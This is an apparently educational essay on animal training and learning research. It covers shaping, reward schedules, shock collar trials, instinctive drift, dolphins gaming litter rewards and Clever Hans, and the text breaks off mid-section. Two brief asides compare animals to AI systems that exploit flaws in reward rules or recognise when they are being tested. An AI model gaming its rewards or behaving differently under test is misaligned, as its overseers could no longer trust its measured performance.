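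Many trainers mark the right moment with a clicker, a small box that makes a sharp sound. They first click and feed the dog repeatedly until it associates the sound with food. The click can then mark the exact instant when the dog gets something right, even if the treat takes a few seconds to arrive. To teach the dog to press the switch with its nose, the trainer could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a first approximation that the dog already offers, such as looking at the switch.
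2. Click at the moment it looks.
3. Pay with a treat after every click.
4. Raise the criterion once the dog succeeds in about eight tries out of ten. Click only for a step towards the switch, then for touching it, then for pressing hard enough to turn on the light.
5. Step back if success falls below about half, and pay for the easier version again.
6. Attach a cue. Say "light" just before the dog presses, and later pay only for presses that follow the word.
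7. Vary the setting by practising with other switches, in other rooms and with other people.
8. Thin the rewards gradually, so that the dog keeps pressing without a treat every time.

The thresholds in this example are rules of thumb. Raising the criterion works because a dog that suddenly gets no click for a touch tends to try something slightly different, such as pushing harder. The trainer then picks the variation she wants, much as a breeder picks among the animals in a herd.

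Timing matters because a dog learns the behavior the trainer actually rewards. If a trainer teaching a dog to touch a switch clicks late, after the dog has turned round for its treat, she may teach it to touch the switch and spin away. Some animals also learn to exploit a loosely defined reward rule.

### Reward schedules and extinction

A schedule is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward. Rewarding every response establishes a new behaviour fastest. A fixed-ratio schedule gives a reward after a set number of responses, such as five, and animals often pause after each reward. On a variable-ratio schedule, the number changes unpredictably around an average, as on a slot machine, which makes animals respond quickly and steadily. Interval schedules reward the first response after a certain time has passed. If that time is fixed, the animal tends to respond less just after a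 reward and more as the next one comes due.

When rewards stop altogether, the behaviour gradually fades, which psychologists call extinction. The behaviour often gets more intense first. A dog that has always got food by barking at the table will bark louder when the food stops, and an owner who gives in at that point rewards the louder bark.

Behaviour usually lasts longer in extinction if rewards were already occasional. One explanation is that the animal takes longer to notice the change. If a dog gets a treat for each press with probability p, the chance of n presses in a row without one is

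(1 − p)ⁿ.

A dog that has received a treat for every press encounters something new the first time a press goes unrewarded. If each press instead has a 0.2 probability of being rewarded, the probability of ten unrewarded presses in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and it doesn't drop below 1% until the run reaches 21. Rewarding a trained behaviour less often therefore makes it more durable, but not permanent.

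Extinction also leaves much of the original learning intact. An extinguished behaviour can return after a break, or when the animal goes somewhere new.

Behavior learned to avoid punishment can be especially persistent. In 1953 Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne put dogs in a box with an electrified floor and turned off a light shortly before each shock. The dogs learned to jump over a barrier when the light went out. A dog that always jumps in time never finds out whether the shock is still on, so it has little reason to stop jumping.

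Trainers can also adjust rewards to favour one kind of mistake over another. In *A canine model to evaluate the effect of exercise intensity and duration*, dogs had to signal when they smelled a target odour and ignore other smells. The team rewarded every correct alert but gradually cut the reward rate for correctly ignoring a sample to 40%, to keep the dogs alerting. At the end of training, the dogs missed 2% of targets and gave false alerts on 5% of the other samples.

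Rewarding an animal only some of the time may be bad for it. *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks* describes a randomised trial in which some dogs got food after every click and others after 60% of clicks. Both groups learned equally fast, but the dogs rewarded less often behaved more pessimistically in a later test of mood.

### Why a behaviour may fail in a new place

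A dog that has learned to sit on command in the kitchen may ignore the command in the park. Anything present when the dog was rewarded can become part of the signal, including the floor, the trainer's posture and the treat bag on her belt. The park also offers competing rewards, such as squirrels to chase. Trainers call it generalisation when an animal performs a behaviour in situations where it has not practised it.

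The drop in accuracy can be modest if training is varied and the task stays much the same. In *Utilizing Odor-Adsorbed Filter Papers for Detection Canine Training*, dogs learned the smell of fire ants from scented paper. In tests with live ants, they found 96% to 100% of targets, and false responses averaged 3%. On samples from wire culverts at an airport in Taiwan, a partly different group of dogs found 87.5%, with 7.8% false responses.

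Trainers can reduce the problem by practising in the new setting. Explosives dogs that had trained on other kinds of container found more C4 and TNT in sealed parcels after a training session with parcels, according to *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches*. This helps with settings the trainer has anticipated, but gives less assurance about unexpected ones.

### Guide dogs that fail and guide dogs that qualify

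Guide-dog schools choose suitable breeds, raise most puppies in volunteers' homes and train them for months, yet many dogs never qualify. *Enhancing the Selection and Performance of Working Dogs* reports that 50% to 70% of assistance dogs leave professional programmes without graduating, as do up to 80% of those from shelters. Behaviour is the most common reason.

*Rejections in an non-purpose bred assistance dog population* reports that an organisation that took its dogs from the general population rejected only 40% of them. It contrasts this with an American organisation that bred its own dogs, where 43% succeeded over 13 years, even excluding dogs that left for medical reasons or to become breeders. This is probably because an organisation with many puppies can be stricter. Graduation rates therefore depend on the standard as well as the training, and a low rate doesn't show that the trainers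 are bad at their job.

In Britain, *An evidence-based decision assistance model for predicting training outcome* followed 1,401 dogs from the charity Guide Dogs. They entered formal training at an average age of 14.4 months. Dogs that qualified did so at 22 months on average, while those that the charity withdrew for behaviour left earlier, at 17 months.

The working lives of qualified guide dogs are a better test of reliability. *A New Metric for Quantifying the Relative Impact of Risk Factors* found that about 70% work until retirement, 14% stop early for health reasons and 16% stop early because of their behaviour. *Application of Survival Analysis and Multistate Modeling to Understand Animal Behavior* found that withdrawals for behaviour continue at a roughly constant rate from about two years of age to eight and a half. If the 16% are spread evenly over that period, about 2.5% of a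 group of new guide dogs will be withdrawn for behaviour each year.

This is an impressive record for animals that lead blind people through traffic. But it comes from a system of breeding, training and repeated testing that removes about half the candidates before they start work and some of the rest afterwards. The record is therefore much stronger evidence that the whole system works than that training can make any given dog reliable.

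### Rats that detect disease

Detection work is easier to score, because each sample either contains the target or doesn't. The hit rate is the share of targets that the animal indicates, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other samples that it indicates. Scoring needs both, because an animal that indicates every sample has a perfect hit rate. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* cites one pass mark that requires the hit rate to exceed the false-alarm rate by 70 percentage points.

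The organisation APOPO trains giant African pouched rats to detect landmines and tuberculosis. The seven rats in *Evaluation of Giant African Pouched Rats for Detection of Pulmonary Tuberculosis* had learned to pause for at least five seconds over sputum from infected patients. Before the study, they practised on 196 samples of known status from the clinic that supplied the test samples, to get used to its containers and other local differences. During the tests, the staff did not know which samples were positive, so they could not accidentally prompt the rats, as handlers sometimes do.

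*Scent detection of Brucella abortus by African giant pouched rats* reports results for another disease, brucellosis, which cattle can pass to people. The rats indicated 88% of *Brucella* samples and 1% of the others. When the researchers added cultures of a different bacterium, *E. coli*, the hit rate fell to 82% and the false-alarm rate rose to 6%. These results still meet the 70-point pass mark, but the unfamiliar distractor made false alarms about five times as frequent.

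The same rat can be very useful or nearly useless, depending on how common the disease is. If a third of the samples are positive, a rat with an 82% hit rate and a 6% false alarm rate is right about seven times in eight when it indicates a sample. If only 1% are positive, then out of 10,000 samples it will indicate 82 correctly and nearly 600 wrongly, so it is right only about one time in eight. A second test can separate the correct indications from the false ones, if there is enough money to test several hundred samples.

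Rewards are also harder to give during real screening, because a trainer can reward only answers she knows to be correct, and nobody knows the samples' status yet. Mixing in samples of known status solves this as long as the rat can't tell them apart from the rest. If it could, it might work hard only on the samples that earn rewards.

### Electronic collars and recall training

Electronic collars give a dog a shock, usually by remote control. A trainer can use the shock to punish the dog from a distance, or teach the dog to avoid it by obeying, often after a warning vibration. Opponents object to the pain and argue that rewards work at least as well.

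For *The Welfare Consequences and Efficacy of Training Pet Dogs*, Cooper, Cracknell and colleagues (2014) began by filming nine dogs during ordinary training with shock collars. Eight were being trained because they chased sheep, and most of their trainers used the highest setting with no warning signal. After the shocks, the dogs were tense 50% of the time, up from 10%, and yelped 13 times, up from zero.

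The main study involved 63 dogs in three groups of 21. Trainers nominated by the collar manufacturers taught one group with electronic collars and a second without them. Trainers from an association that rejects the collars taught the third group, mainly with rewards. Every dog wore a real or dummy collar so that people scoring the videos could not tell the groups apart. Training lasted up to five days, with two sessions of about 15 minutes a day. *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars* (China, Mills and Cooper, 2020) reports a later analysis of how well the dogs obeyed in the same videos. The last row comes from the owners' questionnaires in the 2014 study.

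| Measure | Collar trainers, with collars | Collar trainers, without collars | Reward trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came at the first command | 71.0% | 72.4% | 82.5% |
| Sat at the first command | 76.8% | 72.7% | 83.5% |
| Did not come at all | 2.7% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Average delay before coming | 1.35 s | 1.24 s | 1.13 s |
| Owners confident of continuing | 16 of 21 | 18 of 19 | 21 of 21 |

China and colleagues conclude that the collars are unnecessary for teaching recall. The first two columns support this best, because the same people trained both groups and the collar made no clear difference. The reward group's lead is harder to interpret because those dogs also had different trainers, at a different place and in a milder season.

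The evidence on stress has the same weakness. Dogs in the collar group were tense more often and yawned more than dogs with reward trainers, but they were not significantly tenser than dogs that the collar group's trainers taught without collars. Salivary cortisol, a stress hormone, was higher in the reward group than in those dogs taught without collars, but this difference existed before training, so it is probably weak evidence about the methods.

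Neither analysis shows whether a dog would stop in the middle of a chase. Of the 63 dogs, 51 were in training mainly because they chased things, but the livestock in the training field were in pens, and the dogs were usually on a long lead and within a metre of the trainer about 70% of the time. The dogs also obeyed about as well on the first day as on the last, which leaves little for any method to improve.

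### Stopping dogs that chase a lure

Johnson and Wynne (2024), in *Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods*, tested three ways of training dogs to stop chasing a lure. They recruited 30 dogs, kept the 19 that consistently chased a strip of plastic on a fast-moving line, and randomly assigned them to the three methods. The signal to stop was the word "banana". In one group, the trainer said "banana" and gave a shock when a dog reached the lure. In the other two groups, the word meant that a treat had dropped into a bowl at the starting point. One of these food groups faced the lure at full speed from the beginning, while the other began with a stationary lure.

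All six shock-collar dogs in the analysis stopped chasing the moving lure within two sessions, and none of the 11 food-trained dogs ever stopped. The analysis excludes two collar dogs that received more than the permitted 20 shocks, but Johnson and Wynne report that including them would not have changed the conclusions. Chance is a poor explanation for this split. If the training had made no difference and six of the 17 dogs were going to stop anyway, the probability that those six would be exactly the ones with collars is 1 in 12,376.

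On the last day, the dogs took four tests without shocks or treats. The collar dogs passed the first three, including one in which the trainer and owner left them alone in the arena. The fourth test used a new arena and a soft toy as the lure. According to the results section, four of the six didn't chase the toy, but the abstract reports that 67% did. The tests seem to be good evidence of obedience without supervision, but they can't show what the dogs would have done without their collars, which they wore throughout the study.

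The comparison put reward training at a disadvantage that the numbers don't show. *What evidence can validate a dog training method?* (Bastos, Warren and Krupenye, 2024) questions whether the protocols were suitable and points out that the food-trained dogs never learned anything to do instead of chasing. The food training also moved much too fast by the usual standards of shaping. The dogs had one 20-minute session to learn what "banana" meant. Only three of the six that began with a stationary lure responded to the word reliably, and all of them ignored it once the lure moved. The trainers did not go back to an easier stage, partly because some dogs would have caught and destroyed a slow lure.

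Johnson and Wynne acknowledge several of these problems. They didn't check how much the dogs valued the treats, and the collar group had one more session with the lure. They deliberately kept the schedules equally short because speed is one of the claimed advantages of collars. The study is therefore strong evidence that shocks can stop a chase quickly, but only weakly indicates what patient reward training could achieve.

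The study also doesn't settle how the shocks affected the dogs' welfare. Every dog in the collar group yelped when shocked. The team found no difference in cortisol, but only nine of the 19 dogs provided a sample every day, far too few to rule one out. Bastos and colleagues dispute the conclusion that the effect on welfare was minimal.

### Stress in ordinary dog classes

Shock collars are only one aversive tool. Vieira de Castro and colleagues studied 92 pet dogs at seven training schools around Porto. Three schools used no aversive methods. Aversive methods made up 22% and 37% of the consequences trainers gave at the two "mixed" schools, and 76% and 84% at the two "aversive" schools.

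The team filmed up to three classes per dog. Dogs licked their lips, a common sign of stress, about 56 times per session in the aversive schools, 18 times in the mixed ones and four times in the reward schools. Treats also make dogs lick their lips, which should have raised the figure for the reward schools, so food doesn't explain the gap. Yawning and crouching followed the same order. Salivary cortisol rose more after class in the aversive group than in the reward group, although the team analysed samples from only 31 dogs.

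The dogs later took a test of mood in an unfamiliar room. They first learned that a bowl on one side always held sausage and a bowl on the other side never did. The experimenters then put the bowl at points in between and timed how long each dog took to reach it. A slow approach suggests the dog doesn't expect food, which psychologists treat as a sign of pessimism. Dogs from the aversive schools were more pessimistic than dogs from the reward schools, so the effect may last beyond the class.

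However, owners had chosen the schools, and the groups differed in the dogs' age and breed and in whether children lived at home. The team adjusted for some of these differences but couldn't adjust for everything. An owner who picks a harsh school may also be harsher at home. The first author, who coded about three-quarters of the videos for signs of stress, knew which schools used which methods.

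*Dogs are more pessimistic if their owners use two or more aversive training methods* reports a similar result in pairs of dogs matched for breed, sex, neutering and age. The matching does not control for why owners chose their methods, and some owners might have turned to punishment because their dog was already anxious or difficult.

DeLeeuw and Williams (2026), in *Professional dog trainers' perspectives on training methods*, note that much of the literature is correlational, and count Johnson and Wynne's small study as the only published randomised trial. Surveys of owners are also correlational. Owners who used rewards to treat chasing or poor recall report more success, but *The use of electronic collars for training domestic dogs* notes that their dogs may have had milder problems to begin with.

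Johnson and Wynne describe a laboratory experiment that gives better evidence about one cause of the stress. Researchers gave beagles shocks at the collar's highest level. Cortisol rose most in dogs shocked at random, and least in dogs shocked only for approaching a simulated prey animal, which they could learn to avoid. The same punishment is therefore probably much more stressful when it is badly timed than when an expert gives it, and few pet owners are experts.

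### The case for punishing a dangerous chase

DeLeeuw and Williams interviewed 35 professional trainers, 18 who used some aversive methods and 17 who used none. Both groups said they used rewards more than any other method. They disagreed about particular situations, and the strongest argument for aversive tools concerned dogs that chase. One trainer said, "No amount of food reward can compete with the innate desire to chase prey." A dog may be shot for chasing sheep or run over while chasing cars. If a few shocks prevent this and let the dog spend years off the leash, a trainer could reasonably think them kinder than risking its death or keeping it leashed.

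Some evidence suggests the effect can last. New Zealand requires aversion training before dogs may enter kiwi habitats. Trainers give a dog a shock when it touches a stuffed or frozen kiwi. Johnson and Wynne cite a study in which only 12.7% of 55 dogs showed any interest in the models a year later. They also cite records for nearly 1,200 dogs, 89% of which needed just one shock in their first session. The aversion was weaker after three years.

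The dogs may have learned to avoid only the model kiwis, though. In their *Response* to critics, Cooper, Mills and China note that these studies offer no evidence that the aversion carries over to live kiwis, which move and may smell different. Johnson and Wynne describe another study, in which 14 of 114 dogs received shocks for going near sheep. A year later those dogs were less likely to chase sheep, but the dogs that had received no shocks had also lost interest, so part of the change may have come from meeting sheep rather than from the shocks.

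Trainers who reject aversive tools mostly answer that owners can prevent a chase in other ways. One recommended a 50-foot leash, which lets the dog explore but keeps it from running off. About a third accepted that aversive acts could be justified in an emergency, such as a dog fight, but not in normal training.

The leash protects the sheep without hurting the dog, so it is a good solution for most owners on most walks. But using one doesn't test the claim that food can't compete with prey, because a leashed dog can't reach the sheep even if it wants to. To find out whether rewards can stop a chase, someone would have to give reward trainers months instead of days, then test their dogs off the leash.

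## Instinctive drift and other misbehaviour of trained animals

Keller and Marian Breland, students of Skinner who trained animals for shows and advertisements, worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. In 1951 they reported that laboratory methods also worked well outside the laboratory. Ten years later, *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) described a series of failures. Some animals learned a task, did it well for a while, and then stopped doing it properly, even though doing so still earned them food.

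### The raccoon and the pig

For one display, the Brelands wanted a raccoon to put coins in a piggy bank. They first rewarded it for picking up a coin, then for dropping the coin into a metal box. The raccoon rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When the Brelands required two coins, it rubbed them together, sometimes for minutes, and dipped them into the box without dropping them. Raccoons rub and wash their food in much the same way, which may help them remove a crayfish's shell. The rubbing kept getting worse even though it earned no reward, so the Brelands abandoned the display.

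They also trained pigs to carry large wooden coins to a bank several feet away, usually four or five coins for each portion of food. The pigs learned quickly and at first ran back and forth eagerly. After some weeks or months, one pig after another began to drop the coins on the way, root at them and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and no longer earned enough food in a day.

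The Brelands summarised instinctive drift as "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior." An animal replaces a trained behaviour with one typical of its species, even though this delays or loses the reward.

Instinctive drift was a problem for the law of effect, because rooting the coin along the floor delayed the pigs' food and took more work than carrying it, so the rooting should have faded. The pigs rooted even more when the Brelands made them hungrier, even though food is worth more to a hungry pig. The Brelands concluded that trainers could not treat a new animal as a blank slate, ignore differences between species, or assume that any signal can trigger any response equally well.

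The law of effect makes the behaviour of some of the Brelands' chickens harder to explain than the pig's. The pig did get food in the end, which may have accidentally rewarded the rooting that came before it. In one chicken exhibit, a hen received food after pecking a plastic capsule off the end of a slide to a waiting customer. About 20% of the hens began to drag capsules into the cage and pound them on the floor, as if breaking open a seed pod. Some did this with more than half of their capsules, though it never earned them anything.

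Another group of hens had learned to swing a miniature baseball bat by pulling a loop from inside a cage. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, the hens jumped onto the field and chased the ball, so the Brelands put the cage back. The hens had performed reliably partly because the cage had kept them from the ball.

The 1961 paper is a short report by working trainers, with no control groups and no count of the pigs that drifted, but laboratory research supports it. *It Takes More Than Fish* (Kuczaj and Xitco, 2002) describes a 1978 experiment in which rats had to drop a metal ball into a slot to get food. The rats pawed and gnawed the ball instead, and did so more the longer they had gone without food.

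Exchanging an object for food doesn't always lead to drift. Kuczaj and Xitco also describe chimpanzees that pressed a key 125 times for each token and had to put 50 tokens into a slot before they got any food, a total of 6,250 presses. Chimpanzees differ from pigs in many ways, but the comparison suggests that drift depends on the species and the object as well as on the reward rule.

Many behaviour analysts thought the Brelands were abandoning the field. According to CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey interprets misbehavior of organisms*, Skinner thought so too at first, though he and the Brelands later reconciled.

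### Pigeons that peck away their food

In 1968 Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins tested whether pigeons would learn to peck a lit disc, called a key, without shaping. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) describes the experiment. The key lit up briefly, then grain arrived whatever the pigeon did. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key at least once in 160 trials, and most of them first did so between trials 20 and 40. A pigeon could not have learned its first peck through reward, because it had not yet pecked the key and been fed. Pigeons did not reliably peck when the light didn't come before the food.

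Psychologists used the name autoshaping for the new finding that a bird can come to peck a key through Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another. Until then, they had mostly associated this kind of learning with reflexes such as salivation, and pecking a key was a standard example of behaviour controlled by its consequences.

In 1969, David and Harriet Williams lit a key for six seconds and then gave the pigeon food only if it had not pecked the key. A pigeon could get all the food by doing nothing. All ten pigeons trained under this rule from the start began to peck, and nine kept pecking. Others that had earned food by pecking continued for more than 1,000 trials after the rule changed. According to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, only one pigeon in the first experiment collected more than 90% of the available food.

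The pigeon's own restraint helps to keep this behaviour going. Whenever it doesn't peck, food follows the light, and the light becomes a better signal for food. In a very simple model, a pigeon pecks on a share q of trials, so food follows the light on the remaining 1 − q. If its tendency to peck settles at the share of lights that food follows, then

q = 1 − q, so q = 0.5.

This pigeon would lose half its food indefinitely. Real pigeons varied a lot, but the more detailed computer model in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* also produced simulated pigeons that kept pecking and lost almost half their food.

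Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, used two keys to test whether pigeons keep pecking because they fail to notice that it loses them food. Pecking the red key cancelled the food, pecking the white key did not affect it, and food came equally often with both. The rule affected the pigeons' behaviour but did not stop them from pecking the red key.

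Pecks may also have more than one cause. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, found that rewards changed how often pigeons made long pecks but not short ones. They proposed that short pecks come from the pigeon's normal way of feeding. A trainer who counts pecks without timing them would therefore count together a behaviour she can control through rewards and one she mostly can't.

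### Feeding systems and prepared associations

One explanation for the raccoon's behaviour, given by Kuczaj and Xitco, is that the coin had become a substitute for food, so the animal treated it as food. But Lewon and Domjan describe an experiment in which rats approached a light that came before food, yet went to the food cup when a clicker came before the same food. If animals simply transferred their response from the food to the signal, both signals should have produced much the same behaviour.

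William Timberlake, a psychologist at Indiana University, proposed that a reward activates a feeding system, a set of inherited behaviours for searching for, catching, handling and eating food. Which of these behaviours the animal performs depends on how long it expects to wait and which objects are nearby. In an experiment he published with colleagues in 1982, a metal ball rolled across the floor before rats got food. Some rats had to intercept the ball to earn the food, while others only had to see it roll past. Both groups seized the ball and handled it like food. In an earlier study with Douglas Grant, the signal for food was another live rat. The hungry rats sniffed and groomed it rather than gnawing it, which is hard to explain if a signal becomes a substitute for food.

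Timberlake's account also helps explain a detail in the Brelands' report. The hens usually pecked stationary capsules correctly and began to grab them only after the capsules started to roll. A small moving object probably resembles an insect more than a stationary one does. The type of reward also affects the behaviour. Lewon and Domjan report that rats licked and gnawed a lever that signalled food, but mostly sniffed and pawed one that signalled pleasant electrical stimulation of the brain.

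Animals also learn some associations far more easily than others. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink flavoured water from a spout that produced a flash and a click with each lick. They then made some rats ill and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had been ill later avoided only the flavour, while the shocked rats avoided only the flash and click.

A weak signal can't explain this, because each signal worked well with one of the two consequences. Martin Seligman later called such associations "prepared", meaning that evolution has made them easy to learn. Wild rats that eat something poisonous can usually identify it by taste, whereas sights and sounds are better warnings of an attack. A trainer who shocks a rat for eating the wrong food may therefore teach it to fear the place or the noise without making it dislike the food.

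### Superstitious pigeons

Skinner had reported another kind of unnecessary behaviour in 1948. He gave hungry pigeons food every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six of the eight developed a habit they repeated between deliveries, such as turning in circles or thrusting their heads into a corner of the cage. Skinner proposed that each pigeon happened to be doing something when food arrived, so it did that more often, which made it likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery. He compared these habits to human superstitions.

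The explanation implies that accidental rewards can maintain almost any behaviour. Later researchers tested this by training pigeons to peck a key for food and then delivering food regardless of pecking. The pigeons had been pecking just before the food came, so accidental rewards should have kept them pecking. But *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* reports that pecking declined in many of these experiments, often almost to zero.

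John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated Skinner's procedure and recorded what the pigeons did throughout the interval between food deliveries. Soon after eating, the pigeons turned, paced or flapped their wings, and these activities varied from bird to bird. As the next delivery approached, most pecked. Skinner's account doesn't easily explain why different pigeons ended up with the same habit, since the food should by chance have rewarded different movements in each bird.

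Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) compared learning with evolution by natural selection. In their account, the situation and the expected food first produce a range of behaviours, and reward then eliminates some of them. They applied this account to autoshaping and instinctive drift. If they are right, an animal that expects food will keep producing feeding behaviour, whatever the trainer rewards.

### Dolphins paid for litter

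Animals can also frustrate a trainer by doing exactly what earns the reward. Futility Closet's *Tursiops Economicus* (2022) retells the story of a trainer named Mullen, who gave his dolphins a fish for every piece of litter they brought him. The pool stayed clean, but in the summer of 1978 a dolphin named Spock brought him one piece of brown paper after another. Mullen grew suspicious and asked an assistant to look through the pool's underwater windows. Spock had a paper bag lodged behind an inlet pipe and was tearing off one piece at a time to exchange for fish. When the whole bag came loose, he pushed it back into place and tore off a small piece.

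Hakai Magazine's *Kelly, the Sassy Dolphin* tells a similar story about a dolphin at another marine park. Kelly also got the same amount of fish for large and small pieces of litter. When no trainer was around to reward her, she hid what she found under a rock and later brought in small pieces.

Neither story is well documented. Mullen told the one about Spock to the psychologist Diana Reiss, and we have it through retellings. Kelly's comes from a magazine article based on her trainers' memories. Spock's is somewhat stronger because someone watched him do it, but it is still an anecdote about one animal. Trainers certainly do reward dolphins for bringing in litter. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Bottlenose dolphins are doing their part in ocean cleanup* reports that staff at a Japanese centre taught three dolphins to exchange litter for food after one fell ill from swallowing some. The dolphins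 now bring in plastic as small as half an inch. They may just be thorough, since plastic drifts into their enclosure from the sea.

The stories also don't show that the dolphins planned anything. A bag might tear by accident the first time, and if the dolphin gets a whole fish for a scrap, ordinary operant conditioning would teach it to tear off more. Kuczaj, Xitco and Gory (2010), in *Can Dolphins Plan their Behavior?*, point out that such behaviour is hard to interpret without knowing how the animal learned it.

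In a controlled test, two dolphins could get a fish from a device by dropping four weights into it. They had only seen human divers carry the weights one at a time, but when the weights were far away, each dolphin soon began to carry several at once. Dolphins can therefore find a more efficient way to earn a reward without being shown it, which makes the litter stories more plausible.

An animal that exploits its reward rule is harder for a trainer to notice than one that drifts toward instinct. A drifting pig earns less and less food, so its trainer can see that something is wrong. A dolphin rewarded for each piece of litter can tear the litter up, earn more fish and look unusually hard-working. The problem gets worse as the animal learns better, as it can with AI systems that exploit flaws in their reward rules.

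### Better tasks and better reward rules

Trainers can avoid much instinctive drift by choosing a task close to what the species already does. The Brelands wanted a chicken to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds. More than half scratched at the floor instead, more persistently as the wait got longer, so the Brelands added a tune and advertised the result as a dancing chicken. Zookeepers have used the same principle for the animals' benefit. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* describes penguins that learned by autoshaping to spend more time at a feeding device in their pool, which also made them swim more.

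Changing the reward may reduce drift when trainers can't change the task. Kuczaj and Xitco describe a young killer whale whose trainers rewarded it with rubbing, toys and play for six months and fed it at random times outside training. It learned as quickly as other whales. This was only one animal, in a trial not designed to test for drift, but a reward other than food should be less likely to activate the feeding system.

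Neither change would have stopped Spock, whose task suited him well. Mullen wanted a clean pool but rewarded the number of pieces, which was a good proxy only until a dolphin learned to make more pieces. If Mullen had given one fish for every 50 grams of litter, a 200-gram bag would have earned four fish whether Spock brought it whole or in 20 pieces. Rewarding weight would have created other temptations, such as bringing up waterlogged rubbish or stones, so Mullen would also have had to decide what counted as litter.

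Rewarding a dolphin only when the pool is clean would match Mullen's aim more closely, but a fish at the end of the day would teach it very little about the bag it had brought in that morning. Trainers therefore usually have to reward an intermediate step and check that it still leads to the outcome they want. Mullen found out about the paper bag only because he sent someone to look through the window.

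## Clever Hans and unintended cues from handlers

A trainer who unknowingly gives an animal the right answers can also misjudge what it has learned. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic. Psychologists now use the term "Clever Hans effect" for apparent competence that depends on unintended cues from people.

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, taught his horse Hans for four years with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters, and rewarded correct answers with bread and carrots. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. By 1904 he appeared to add, work with fractions, read German, give the day of the week for a date and recognise musical notes.

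### An honest owner and a puzzled commission

In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, a zoo director and several scientists, investigated whether von Osten was using tricks. One watched his head, another his eyes and others his hands. They found no deliberate signals and ruled out every kind of unintentional sign then known. They did not claim that Hans could think, though many people took their report to mean that he could.

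There were good reasons to believe von Osten. He never charged admission, reportedly refused 30,000 to 60,000 marks a month from a vaudeville company, and asked for a scientific investigation. When he was away, Hans also answered other people correctly, including the zoologist and traveller Carl Georg Schillings, who had come as a sceptic.

### When nobody knew the answer

The psychologist Carl Stumpf, a member of the commission, then began a longer investigation with his colleague Oskar Pfungst. In *Clever Hans* (1911), Pfungst describes comparing questions whose answers the questioner knew with questions whose answers nobody present knew. In the addition tests, von Osten whispered one number to the horse and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the total.

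| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans got four of 14 calendar questions right even though the questioner did not know the answers. But his groom was standing nearby and had worked out those four dates, so hiding the answers from only the questioner was not enough to rule out cues.

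To find out how Hans was getting the answers, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. Pfungst separately counted another 11 trials in which he could not tell whether Hans had looked round.

That precaution mattered because von Osten had at first supplied smaller blinders, which left it in doubt whether Hans could see in 39 of 108 trials. Hans was right in 72% of those. If Pfungst had counted them as trials in which the horse could not see, Hans would have scored about 53% in that condition and would have seemed able to answer without seeing.

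### A slight movement of the head

Pfungst eventually saw the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward slightly to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped about three-tenths of a second later. Schillings and the other successful questioners made the same movement without realising it.

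Pfungst then deliberately used his posture to control Hans's answers. He asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for three plus four, stayed bent until 14, and got 14. He could also start the horse tapping without asking anything, by stooping to write a note. Hans tapped faster when the questioner leaned further forward, which people tended to do for large numbers. Admirers had taken the faster tapping for large numbers as another sign of intelligence.

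Pfungst's own head still moved at the right moment when he concentrated on a number, even though he knew about the movement. To see how common this was, he took the horse's place in the laboratory. He asked 25 people, one at a time, to think of a number or a sum while he tapped with his hand and watched them. All but two made the involuntary movement, which he estimated was usually less than a millimetre, and none worked out what he was looking for.

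In a second experiment, 12 people each thought of a word such as "up", "left" or "no", chosen from four or six possibilities. Pfungst watched their heads and eyes and guessed the right word in 73% of 350 trials. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time at most.

Von Osten had noticed some of this without understanding it. He showed Pfungst that if he asked Hans for seven but stood up at five, the horse stopped at five, which he blamed on caprice. When Hans got a sum wrong, von Osten called him stubborn. He also taught lessons in a strict order and never asked a question far beyond what he had taught. If he had asked for the logarithm of 1,000, Hans would have tapped the right answer, and von Osten might have become suspicious.

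Hans could have earned his carrots either by counting or by watching for his questioner's head to rise, and von Osten would have rewarded both. Hans did learn something difficult, but the public tests measured his sensitivity to the questioner, although people thought they measured arithmetic. AI systems that rely on shortcuts or recognise when they are being tested raise a similar problem.

### Police dogs and marked locations

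A detection dog also works beside a person who wants a particular answer, and dogs are unusually attentive to people. Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested 18 teams trained to find drugs, explosives or both. Each team made two sets of four short searches, none of which contained a target. In each set, one search area had a piece of paper, which the researchers falsely told the handler marked the location of a scent. Another had hidden sausage and tennis balls to attract the dog, one had both the paper and the decoys, and one had neither.

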